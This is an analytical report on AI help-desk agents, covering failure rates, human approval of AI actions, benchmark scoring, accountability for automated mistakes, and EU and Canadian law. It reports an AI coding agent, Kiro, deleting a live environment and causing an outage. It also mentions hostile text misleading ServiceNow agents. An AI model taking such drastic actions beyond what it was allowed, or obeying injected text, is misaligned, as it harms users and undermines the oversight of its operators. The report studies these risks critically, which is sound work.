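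Nearly half of the failures were labeled "target not found", meaning the user, account or group wasn't where the agent expected it. Another 29.3% involved invalid input. Fixify blames out-of-date identity records for many of these failures. Techstrong.it notes that some were harmless because somebody had already made the change.

A missing target is also a fairly safe failure, because the operation stops. Out-of-date records are more dangerous when they lead the agent to the wrong target. If two employees are called Maria Lopez and the agent adds the wrong one to the payroll group, the software will record a success. The 9.6% therefore overstates some problems and misses others, and a company would have to check a sample of the operations recorded as successful to learn how many were mistakes.

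### Why did analysts reject fewer proposals?

Analysts rejected about 23% of the proposed actions overall, but the monthly rate fell from 27% in March to 16% in June. Fixify takes this as a sign that the agents' proposals came closer to what analysts would accept, but analysts may also have been reading the proposals less carefully.

The rejection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. Let $e$ be the share of proposals that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong proposals that analysts catch, and $f$ the share of good ones that they refuse. The rejection rate is then

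$$e\,r + (1-e)\,f.$$

The table uses invented values that reproduce Fixify's two monthly rates.

| | March | June, if proposals improved | June, if review got laxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong | 30% | 16% | 30% |
| Wrong proposals that analysts catch | 80% | 80% | 44% |
| Good proposals that analysts refuse | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Proposals rejected | 27% | 16% | 16% |
| Proposals that are wrong but approved | 6% | 3% | 17% |

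Between March and June, the number of wrong actions that get through halves in one scenario and nearly triples in the other. A manager who sees only the rejection rate can't tell which has happened.

The best evidence that the proposals improved is that the median plan shrank from 18 steps to 13 and, according to Fixify, plans became more focused even after it allowed for changes in the types of request. Plans with fewer speculative steps should give analysts less to refuse. But studies of coding agents have found that people refuse less as requests accumulate, and Fixify's analysts presumably saw thousands. Both explanations may be true. Okoone adds that companies may have given the agents more suitable tasks over time. The data also covered only part of March and part of June, so an unusual week could have affected either month's rate.

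Fixify has an obvious interest in the favourable explanation, though it acknowledges that these early adopters aren't typical of IT departments. It could test the explanation fairly easily by having a second analyst review a random sample of each month's proposals without seeing the first analyst's decisions. If the second analysts found as many wrong proposals in June as in March, the first analysts had become less careful.

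Fixify also uses approvals and rejections as signals to improve the system, so its agents could learn from careless approvals.

### Does automation make tickets 16 times faster?

In March 2026, Fixify reported that help desks that automated at least 75% of their work resolved tickets in a median of 4.4 hours, while those without automation took 71 hours, according to TMCnet (2026). Channel Dive reports that the analysis covered more than 50,000 tickets from over 30 organisations across 14 months.

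Fixify compared different help desks, and those that automate most of their work may receive easier requests. Suppose that an easy ticket takes 4 hours and a hard one takes 71 hours at every help desk, whether or not AI handles it. The median would then be 4 hours at a help desk where 60% of tickets are easy and 71 hours at one where 40% are. Automation would have saved no time, yet the medians would differ by more than those Fixify found.

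Automation surely saves some time, since software can reset a password at three in the morning. Comparing the same kinds of ticket before and after each help desk introduced automation would show more clearly how much time it saves. The first response came after an average of four minutes with automation and five without, so almost all of the difference arose after that.

### When the AI advises and engineers act

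D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe a more cautious arrangement at Amazon Web Services. The AI read each new ticket, searched the team's runbooks and the relevant logs, and posted a diagnosis with recommended steps. The eight engineers who took turns on call decided what to do and made any repairs themselves. They ran an online data service rather than an employee help desk, so most incidents were automatic alarms.

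The study ran for 17 weeks and covered 232 tickets. In the second part, the AI also reviewed each resolved ticket and suggested changes to the runbook. D'Antonio and Xie report that resolution times trended downward, but their weekly figures don't show a decline over the study as a whole.

| | First 8 weeks | Next 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm tickets | 68 | 135 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
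| Customer tickets | 9 | 20 |
| Average time to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
| Runbook changes per week | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Resolution times fell for part of the study, with the average for alarms dropping from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 in the eighth. But in the second part, that average rose from under one day one week to almost nine the next. With only 10 or 20 tickets a week, a single fault that takes a long time to fix can move the average that much, especially since one incident could produce several tickets and the researchers left the duplicates in.

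The AI posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds, but the ticketing system gave resolution times in whole days, rounded down, so a ten-minute repair and a 23-hour one both counted as zero. If the AI saved engineers an hour per ticket, these figures would hardly show it. The study also had no comparison group and no measurement from before the AI arrived, so the slower second part doesn't show that the AI did harm. D'Antonio and Xie say they would have preferred to measure time to diagnosis, which the AI could affect more directly.

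The team made fewer runbook changes per week after the AI started suggesting them, probably because the team had twice as many tickets to handle. Engineers had to turn each suggestion into a change and review it, and they had less time for that in busy weeks, so their workload limited how many suggestions they could use.

The study's individual cases are more informative than its averages. The AI once suggested adding a check of a log file that didn't exist in that system, and an engineer caught the mistake during review. When a faulty internal library caused a new kind of incident, the AI found only a loosely related runbook. The engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing instructions. If the assistant had been free to act on its own, it might have followed the wrong runbook on a live system. Industry analyst Chirag Mehta argues in BizTech Magazine (2026) that agents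 can handle Tier 1 work but aren't ready for broad autonomy on ambiguous, risky or poorly documented problems.

### Tests with written support policies

Companies rarely publish their assistants' mistakes, so buyers also look at benchmarks, which test every model on the same cases. The best known for support work is tau-bench, a family of tests that began in 2024 with customer service for a shop and an airline. One model plays the agent, with a written policy and tools that change a database, and another plays the customer. A later version adds telecoms support, in which the customer also operates a phone. This test is the closest of the family to an IT help desk.

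The policies require the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes an order or a booking. They allow it to transfer the customer to a person only if it can't handle the request with its own tools and rules.

The original tests score a case mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. This catches many bad transfers. If the agent hands over a customer whose refund it should have made, the refund is missing and the agent fails. The comparison is a poor check on whether the agent asked for permission, because the right refund produces the same database whether or not the agent asked first. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow a complicated policy to the right result, but a company would have to check the transcripts to see whether it reliably asks for permission.

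Tau-bench also measures consistency by running each case several times and counting it only if the agent succeeds every time. An agent with an independent 90% chance of solving each case on each attempt would succeed on all eight attempts at a case only 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). An agent that always solves nine cases out of ten and never solves the tenth has the same average, but would still score 90% over eight attempts.

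A help desk should prefer the second agent, because it can send the tenth kind of case to an analyst from the start. The first agent has a small chance of failing on any case, so a hand-off rule based on the type of request won't help. However, these results come from simulated customers, played by a model that answers confusing confirmation questions politely and is never short of time.

### Closed cases and solved problems

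Many vendors report containment, often called "deflection", which is the share of cases that end without human involvement, whether or not the problem was solved. For example, Freshworks' *Powered by AI, IT service delivery hits all-time highs* gives a deflection rate of 65.7% for the company's AI agent.

A company can easily raise containment by making its assistant worse, for example by hiding the button for reaching a person, lowering the escalation threshold, or closing every ticket after two days of silence. The invented example below shows what might happen to 1,000 cases if the assistant escalated fewer of them.

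| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the assistant keeps | 400 | 600 |
| Of these, solved | 360 | 450 |
| Cases that reach an analyst | 600 | 400 |
| Of these, solved | 570 | 380 |
| All problems solved | 930 | 830 |

Containment rises from 40% to 60%, and the assistant solves 90 more cases than before. But analysts would have solved 190 of the 200 additional cases it kept, so 100 more employees are left with an unsolved problem. A report to management that gave only the containment rate and the number of cases the assistant solved would make the change look like an improvement.

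In general, if $C$ is containment, $s_a$ the share of its own cases that the assistant solves and $s_h$ the share that analysts solve, the share of all problems solved is

$$S = C\,s_a + (1-C)\,s_h.$$

Raising containment increases $S$ only if the assistant solves the additional cases more often than analysts would. The first cases a company automates are usually the easiest, so $s_a$ tends to fall as $C$ rises. A high success rate on password resets doesn't show that the assistant will do as well on the next 200 cases.

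A company might accept some unsolved problems to save its analysts' time. If each contact takes 26.5 minutes, as in Amazon's records, keeping 200 more cases away from analysts saves them about 88 hours. However, in Fixify's data, 22% of tickets involved a problem that stopped the employee from working. If the same share applies to the 100 extra unsolved problems, 22 employees can't work. If each of them loses half a day, together they lose about as much time as the analysts save.

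To measure how many problems were solved, a help desk can check the VPN connection again later, ask the requester the next day, and count repeat contacts. None of these is enough alone. The VPN may connect but drop every ten minutes, satisfied people often don't answer surveys, and employees who have given up won't contact the help desk again. Okoone recommends tracking why analysts reject proposals and whether the same errors recur. This would also help a company find what to repair.

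### What companies say about trust

In October 2026, a survey found that 90% of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% say their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, adds that most respondents want AI to propose workflows while people oversee the important decisions. Many companies therefore seem to use "autonomous" to describe AI that still needs human approval to act.

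The survey came from Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring networks and applications. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) states in a headline that 77% "require" human approval. That is a stronger claim than saying they are hesitant, since a hesitant company can still switch on autonomous mode.

Hesitation seems well founded at many of these companies. About 51% said they lack enough oversight of their AI agents' performance and reliability, and only 41% considered their IT environment ready for autonomous operations. The technical specialists who run the systems were warier than the business and IT leaders, and less confident in their company's governance of AI. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) likewise reports that people with technical skills were the most pessimistic. This is probably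 partly because they know more about what goes wrong and partly because they worry about their jobs. But they would also have to fix the problems caused by a bad change, so their doubts deserve some weight.

Other surveys found very different levels of trust. CIO Influence's *New Research Reveals 84 Percent of IT Leaders Trust AI Agents* reports on a poll by the software company SnapLogic in which 84% of IT leaders trusted AI agents at least as much as people. Fortune (2025) reports that only 6% of companies fully trust agents with core processes, though 72% of respondents think the benefits outweigh the risks. In a Workday survey of 3,000 business leaders, 75% were comfortable working alongside AI agents, but only 24% were comfortable with AI operating without direct human oversight, according to ASIS's *You’re Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers*.

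Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. A manager can trust an assistant as much as a colleague and still want someone to approve its work, because companies don't let trusted colleagues add people to privileged groups without approval either. "Fully trust" is a much stricter standard, and hardly any IT manager would say the company's own staff meet it.

Estimates of how many companies already use autonomous AI also depend on the definition. Gartner (2025) found that 15% of IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. HCLSoftware's *The State of Agentic AI in ITSM 2026*, based on a survey of 256 people who work in IT service management, found that one organisation in four already runs "some level" of autonomous AI. An assistant that resets passwords by itself would probably count in the second survey but not the first. In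 a survey by Dynatrace, another monitoring company, 45% said that difficulty deciding when an agent may act without approval was an obstacle.

All of these surveys asked managers or specialists, but the people who use help-desk assistants are mostly ordinary employees. Mann reports in *The State of AI in IT for 2026* that end users trust AI less than IT professionals do. This contrasts with the 4.29 out of 5 in Amazon's pilot, but Mann's respondents were judging AI in general, while Amazon's had just used one system on their own computers.

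### Trust and appropriate reliance

A high trust score is good only if the assistant is reliable enough to justify it. Researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting a system's help when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Two employees may both give an assistant 4 out of 5 for trust, even though one reads each request and has refused two badly timed reboots while the other has agreed to everything. If the assistant got worse, the second employee would be harmed first.

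Measuring reliance requires both the share of correct proposals that people accept and the share of wrong ones that they reject. Amazon could have estimated both from its pilot if engineers had judged afterwards whether each proposed action was correct. Satisfaction ratings can't replace these measures. Alibaba's customers gave the AI's chats low ratings even when they didn't come back with the same problem, and an employee may be just as pleased with a fast assistant when it gives her access she shouldn't have as when it doesn't.

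Low trust also causes problems on a help desk. Employees who don't trust the assistant will type "human" at once, refuse harmless restarts, or not report the problem at all. A company might improve how employees rely on the assistant by showing them what it checked and by making a person easy to reach. Comments from Amazon's pilot support at least the first measure. The second measure's effect on trust is less clear. Employees who know they can easily reach a person may be more willing to let the assistant try, or they may skip it every time.

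There seems to be no published experiment on an IT help desk that varies either the consent step or access to a person. A company could run a simple one by randomly dividing its employees into two groups and having the assistant ask before restarting services on one group's laptops but not the other's. A separate trial could give one group a button for reaching an analyst from the first message, and the other group the same button only after the first failed fix. The company would then compare how many problems were gone the next day, how often an action interrupted someone's work, and how many people went straight to an analyst.

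Such a trial needs more cases than Amazon's pilot had. A company would need about 1,100 sessions in each group to detect a fall from 80% to 75% in the share of problems solved. At the pilot's rate, about 1,400 computers would produce that many sessions in ten weeks.

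## Who is accountable when an automated action goes wrong?

Suppose an employee's work folder has stopped syncing to the company's cloud storage. She reports the problem, and the assistant traces it to the sync client, the program that copies the files. It asks, "Reset the sync client to fix this error?" and she clicks yes. The reset empties the folder and downloads everything again from the cloud. But 214 files from the past week had never reached the cloud, so the reset deletes them for good. The assistant checks that the folder is syncing again, closes the ticket and records "user approved".

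The entry is true, but anyone who reads it later will probably blame the person who knew least about what a reset does.

### Who could have prevented it?

Accountability can mean having to explain an action, repair the damage or pay for it, and different parties can hold these duties. A fair way to divide them is to ask what each party knew and what it could reasonably have prevented.

The employee knew she had been working in that folder, but the question gave her no reason to think her files were at risk. The company can ask her to read requests, answer truthfully and report a loss quickly. If the request had included a warning that 214 files would disappear, she would bear much more of the responsibility for clicking yes.

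No analyst saw this case before the reset. If one had approved it in supervised mode, he would be accountable for missing a danger that a competent technician would have recognised from the request. But it would be unfair to hold him accountable for facts that weren't on the screen, or for a queue that left him ten seconds per decision.

The IT department had the most control. Its administrators gave the assistant the reset tool, decided that the requester's approval was enough, and could have tested the reset on a laptop with files that hadn't been copied. They could also have prevented the loss with the least work. If employees approve 2,000 resets a year and spend 30 seconds checking their files before each one, the checks take about 17 hours a year, and some people will check the wrong folder. An administrator might need four hours, once, to add a step that backs up the folder before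 every reset. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, and argued that the law should often make that party pay.

The employer decides how many people work in the IT department and whether managers reward the department for resolving requests without human help. If the employer told the department to launch the assistant by spring and left no time for tests, it shares responsibility for the missing test. It should also bear the loss, since the employee was doing her job with a tool the employer gave her.

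The vendor's share of responsibility depends on who built and configured the reset. TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce* reports that ServiceNow's customers set their own escalation thresholds and policies for its AI help-desk specialist. ServiceNow updated its set-up instructions after a security researcher found that hostile text could mislead its agents if customers configured them incorrectly. Keith Kirkpatrick, an industry analyst quoted in the article, considers clean data and access rights the customer's job. He is right that only the customer knows who belongs in its payroll group. But the vendor chooses the default settings, and if many customers make the same mistake, only the vendor can correct it for all of them.

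Customers also can't allow for weaknesses they don't know about. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, a catalogue entry on ServiceNow's product, lists "none found" under both safety evaluations and third-party testing, though such tests may exist. The contract usually settles who pays, and vendors commonly cap their liability, so the customer may pay for a fault that only the vendor can fix.

### The moral crumple zone

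Critics object that approval steps shift blame to people who have little real control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in a critical tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored a filter problem that had recurred for weeks.

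Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, is a closer parallel to a permission gate. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who reacted wrongly. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under that rule, when the handover causes an accident, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Similarly, the sync reset software displayed a question, waited for an answer and did what the employee approved, so it worked correctly by its own specification.

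Elish also contrasts such accidents with the way companies sell automation. In 1986, an aviation expert said that a new Airbus's computers would protect the plane from its pilot's mistakes. ServiceNow told TechTarget that its agents are designed to "know what they don't know" and escalate at that point. If an assistant sold on that promise fails to escalate, the customer can fairly ask both the vendor and its own analyst for an explanation.

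Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer before the press reported the accidents. The employee who lost her files couldn't see the danger either, but nobody will spend months investigating her ticket, and whoever reviews it may look no further than the words "user approved".

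Supporters of approval steps can reply that removing the approver doesn't assign blame any better, and may leave nobody who has to explain the decision. This is a good reply when a named person has the time, information and power to refuse, because that person makes a real choice and is more clearly responsible for it. For example, the owner of a payroll group is accountable for saying yes if they read "she will be able to change payments", have a day to answer and sometimes say no. The employee with the sync problem had the power to refuse but lacked the information.

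A company can check whether the conditions hold by looking at how long approvers take, whether they ever refuse, and whether managers overrule their refusals. The display also matters, because volunteers who saw only a short description approved over half of the unsafe requests. A company that uses such a display shouldn't treat each wrong approval as one person's lapse.

### What a record has to hold

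"User approved" records the user's answer but not what the user was asked. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator needs at least the following details, filled in here for the sync case.

| Part of the record | Entry | What the investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "My folder hasn't updated since Monday" | Whether the fix matched the problem |
| Evidence seen | The logs and help article the assistant read, and the exact words on the employee's screen | Whether either could have revealed the danger |
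| Exact action | The reset command, its options and the folder | What ran, whatever the request called it |
| Rule applied | "Sync reset: ask the requester", with its version and author | Who decided that her yes was enough |
| Approver | Her name, with the question at 10:41:50 and her answer at 10:41:56 | Whether the right person answered, and how quickly |
| Identity used | The assistant's own account | Whether the action went beyond her own rights |
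| Result | Folder updating, 214 files deleted | Whether the assistant's check missed any damage |
| Reversal | Recovery tried at 15:10, no files restored | What loss remains |

With this record, investigators can see that the screen contained no warning and that an administrator had written a rule that treated the reset as harmless. If the help article recommended the reset, the IT department could also use the article's name and version to find other employees who may have lost files.

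The text the approver saw is probably the easiest part of the record to lose, because software often generates it for that one request. Storing a template isn't enough if someone can edit it later.

Current products log much of the rest, though not always in one place. Together, the ServiceNow, AWS and Datadog logs described earlier cover messages, tool calls, rule decisions and some approvers. According to the AI Agent Index, ServiceNow also has a panel of decision logs where users can monitor several agents. Because a ServiceNow workflow and its agents can run under different identities, the record should include the identity used for each step.

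A buyer can test the assistant's logs in an afternoon. One person approves a harmless action, and a colleague who wasn't there tries to work out from the logs what the approver read, what action ran and which rule allowed it. Anything the colleague can't find will also be missing after an accident. The company should limit who can read these logs and how long it keeps them, since file names and chat messages can reveal a good deal about an employee.

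### Was it the AI or the access settings?

A dispute at Amazon about Kiro depended on facts that a full record would contain. Kiro is a coding assistant for engineers rather than a help-desk assistant, but it can also change live systems.

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, reported that AWS engineers had let the company's AI tool Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours. Employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval normally required. One senior employee described this outage and an earlier one as small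 but entirely foreseeable.

Amazon attributed the December outage to user error. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. In a public statement, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. The company also denied that a second event had affected AWS. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that an AI agent had made it.

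Both explanations can be true. The permissions made the deletion possible, and Kiro decided to carry it out. Cost Explorer would have stayed up if Kiro had lacked the permissions or decided differently. Amazon's argument would be stronger if engineers with the same role were about as likely to delete the environment by hand, but an engineer who knew the system would probably have tried something less drastic first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

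Neither account makes clear whether Kiro asked for permission before the deletion. If it did, and made clear that it would delete the environment, the engineer bears much of the responsibility. If it didn't ask, more of the responsibility falls on whoever allowed it to act without asking. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a sensible remedy under either account.

The argument returned in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) described a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a trend of incidents. According to Fortune (2026), someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting the note was written for, which is a good reason to keep incident records in a form that nobody can edit afterwards. Amazon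 said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that an AI agent had taken inaccurate advice from an old wiki, which extends responsibility to whoever should have updated the wiki.

### Is a help desk high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can understand the output, disregard it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months and inform workers before using such a system at work. These duties resemble the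 conditions under which it is fair to hold a named approver accountable.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The rules will now apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include several in employment, from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

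An ordinary help desk probably won't be high-risk even then. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place software for managing trouble tickets outside the category for critical digital infrastructure because it has no direct safety function. The employment category covers decisions about the terms of someone's work, promotion and dismissal, but not every day-to-day operational decision. The draft excludes the allocation of office space, and restarting a VPN service has even less to do with the terms of someone's work. A few added features could make the help desk high-risk.

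| What the AI does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Fixes laptops and sorts tickets by problem | Not high-risk |
| Assigns tickets to analysts by availability or a required qualification | Not high-risk |
| Assigns tickets by each analyst's past speed or ratings | High-risk |
| Systematically rates employees or analysts from their tickets | High-risk |
| Infers customers' anger from their voices and hands them to a person | High-risk |
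| Infers employees' anger from their voices | Banned at work, except for medical or safety reasons |

The last row follows from Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025. It matters for hand-offs because a company might buy a voice assistant built for customer service and leave its anger detector on for employees. Detecting frustration from typed words alone is probably outside these rules, since the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a voice or a face.

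Approval records can create a similar problem. An AI system that uses them to score how carefully analysts review requests is evaluating workers' performance and may be high-risk, even though the assistant that produced the records isn't.

Adding a human approver doesn't avoid the high-risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) count a decision as the AI's if a person formally makes it but relies significantly on the AI's output. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the guidelines the same way, and Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that they also cover agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The Commission published the draft in May 2026. The guidelines acknowledge that even a final version wouldn't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

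Some duties apply to help desks that aren't high-risk. Under Article 50, the maker of an assistant must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the amendments left the general start date for the transparency duties at 2 August 2026. Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the European Union softened this duty in July, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. These measures could start with analysts who approve resets without knowing what the resets delete.

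### When the decision is about the employee

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so companies should check the version in force.

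Most help-desk actions are too minor for Article 22. Restarting a service doesn't significantly affect the employee, and even the loss of 214 files came from a technical repair, not a decision about the employee. But if an assistant judged a contractor's logins suspicious and disabled his account for three days, leaving him unable to work or earn, he could reasonably argue that the decision affected him significantly.

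A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an analyst clicks "approve". European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An analyst who approves every account suspension without reviewing it probably doesn't meet that standard.

An employee who approves a permission request hasn't necessarily given consent under the GDPR either. The law requires consent to be freely given, and regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer freely. A company that needs a legal basis for reading an employee's mailbox should therefore not rely on that approval.

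### Can a company disown its assistant?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, even if he had already travelled. He bought two flights, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

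Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also noted that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

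By the tribunal's reasoning about the link, an employee shouldn't have to look up a help article to find out whether the assistant's question is complete. If the IT department defended itself over the lost files by showing that an article explained what a reset deletes, that reasoning would weaken its case.

The decision carries less weight as law. In a lawyer's commentary, Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental development of older rules about automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially. The case also concerned wrong information given to a paying customer, and the airline's duty of care came from that commercial relationship. An employee's claim against her employer would depend on employment law and her contract, and in the sync case the lost files would usually belong to the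 employer. The principle that a company is responsible for its own software seems likely to apply in the workplace too, but the case doesn't settle how a court would treat an employee who approved the action.

Customers and employees also have different rights to reach a human. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, for example, consumers who buy financial services online can ask for a person when the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. EU countries had to apply that rule from June 2026. The rule doesn't cover an employee who wants an analyst to look at her VPN. Article 22 of the GDPR may entitle her to human intervention in a serious automated decision about her, but for an ordinary repair she depends on her employer's policy or any agreement it has made with its workers' representatives.
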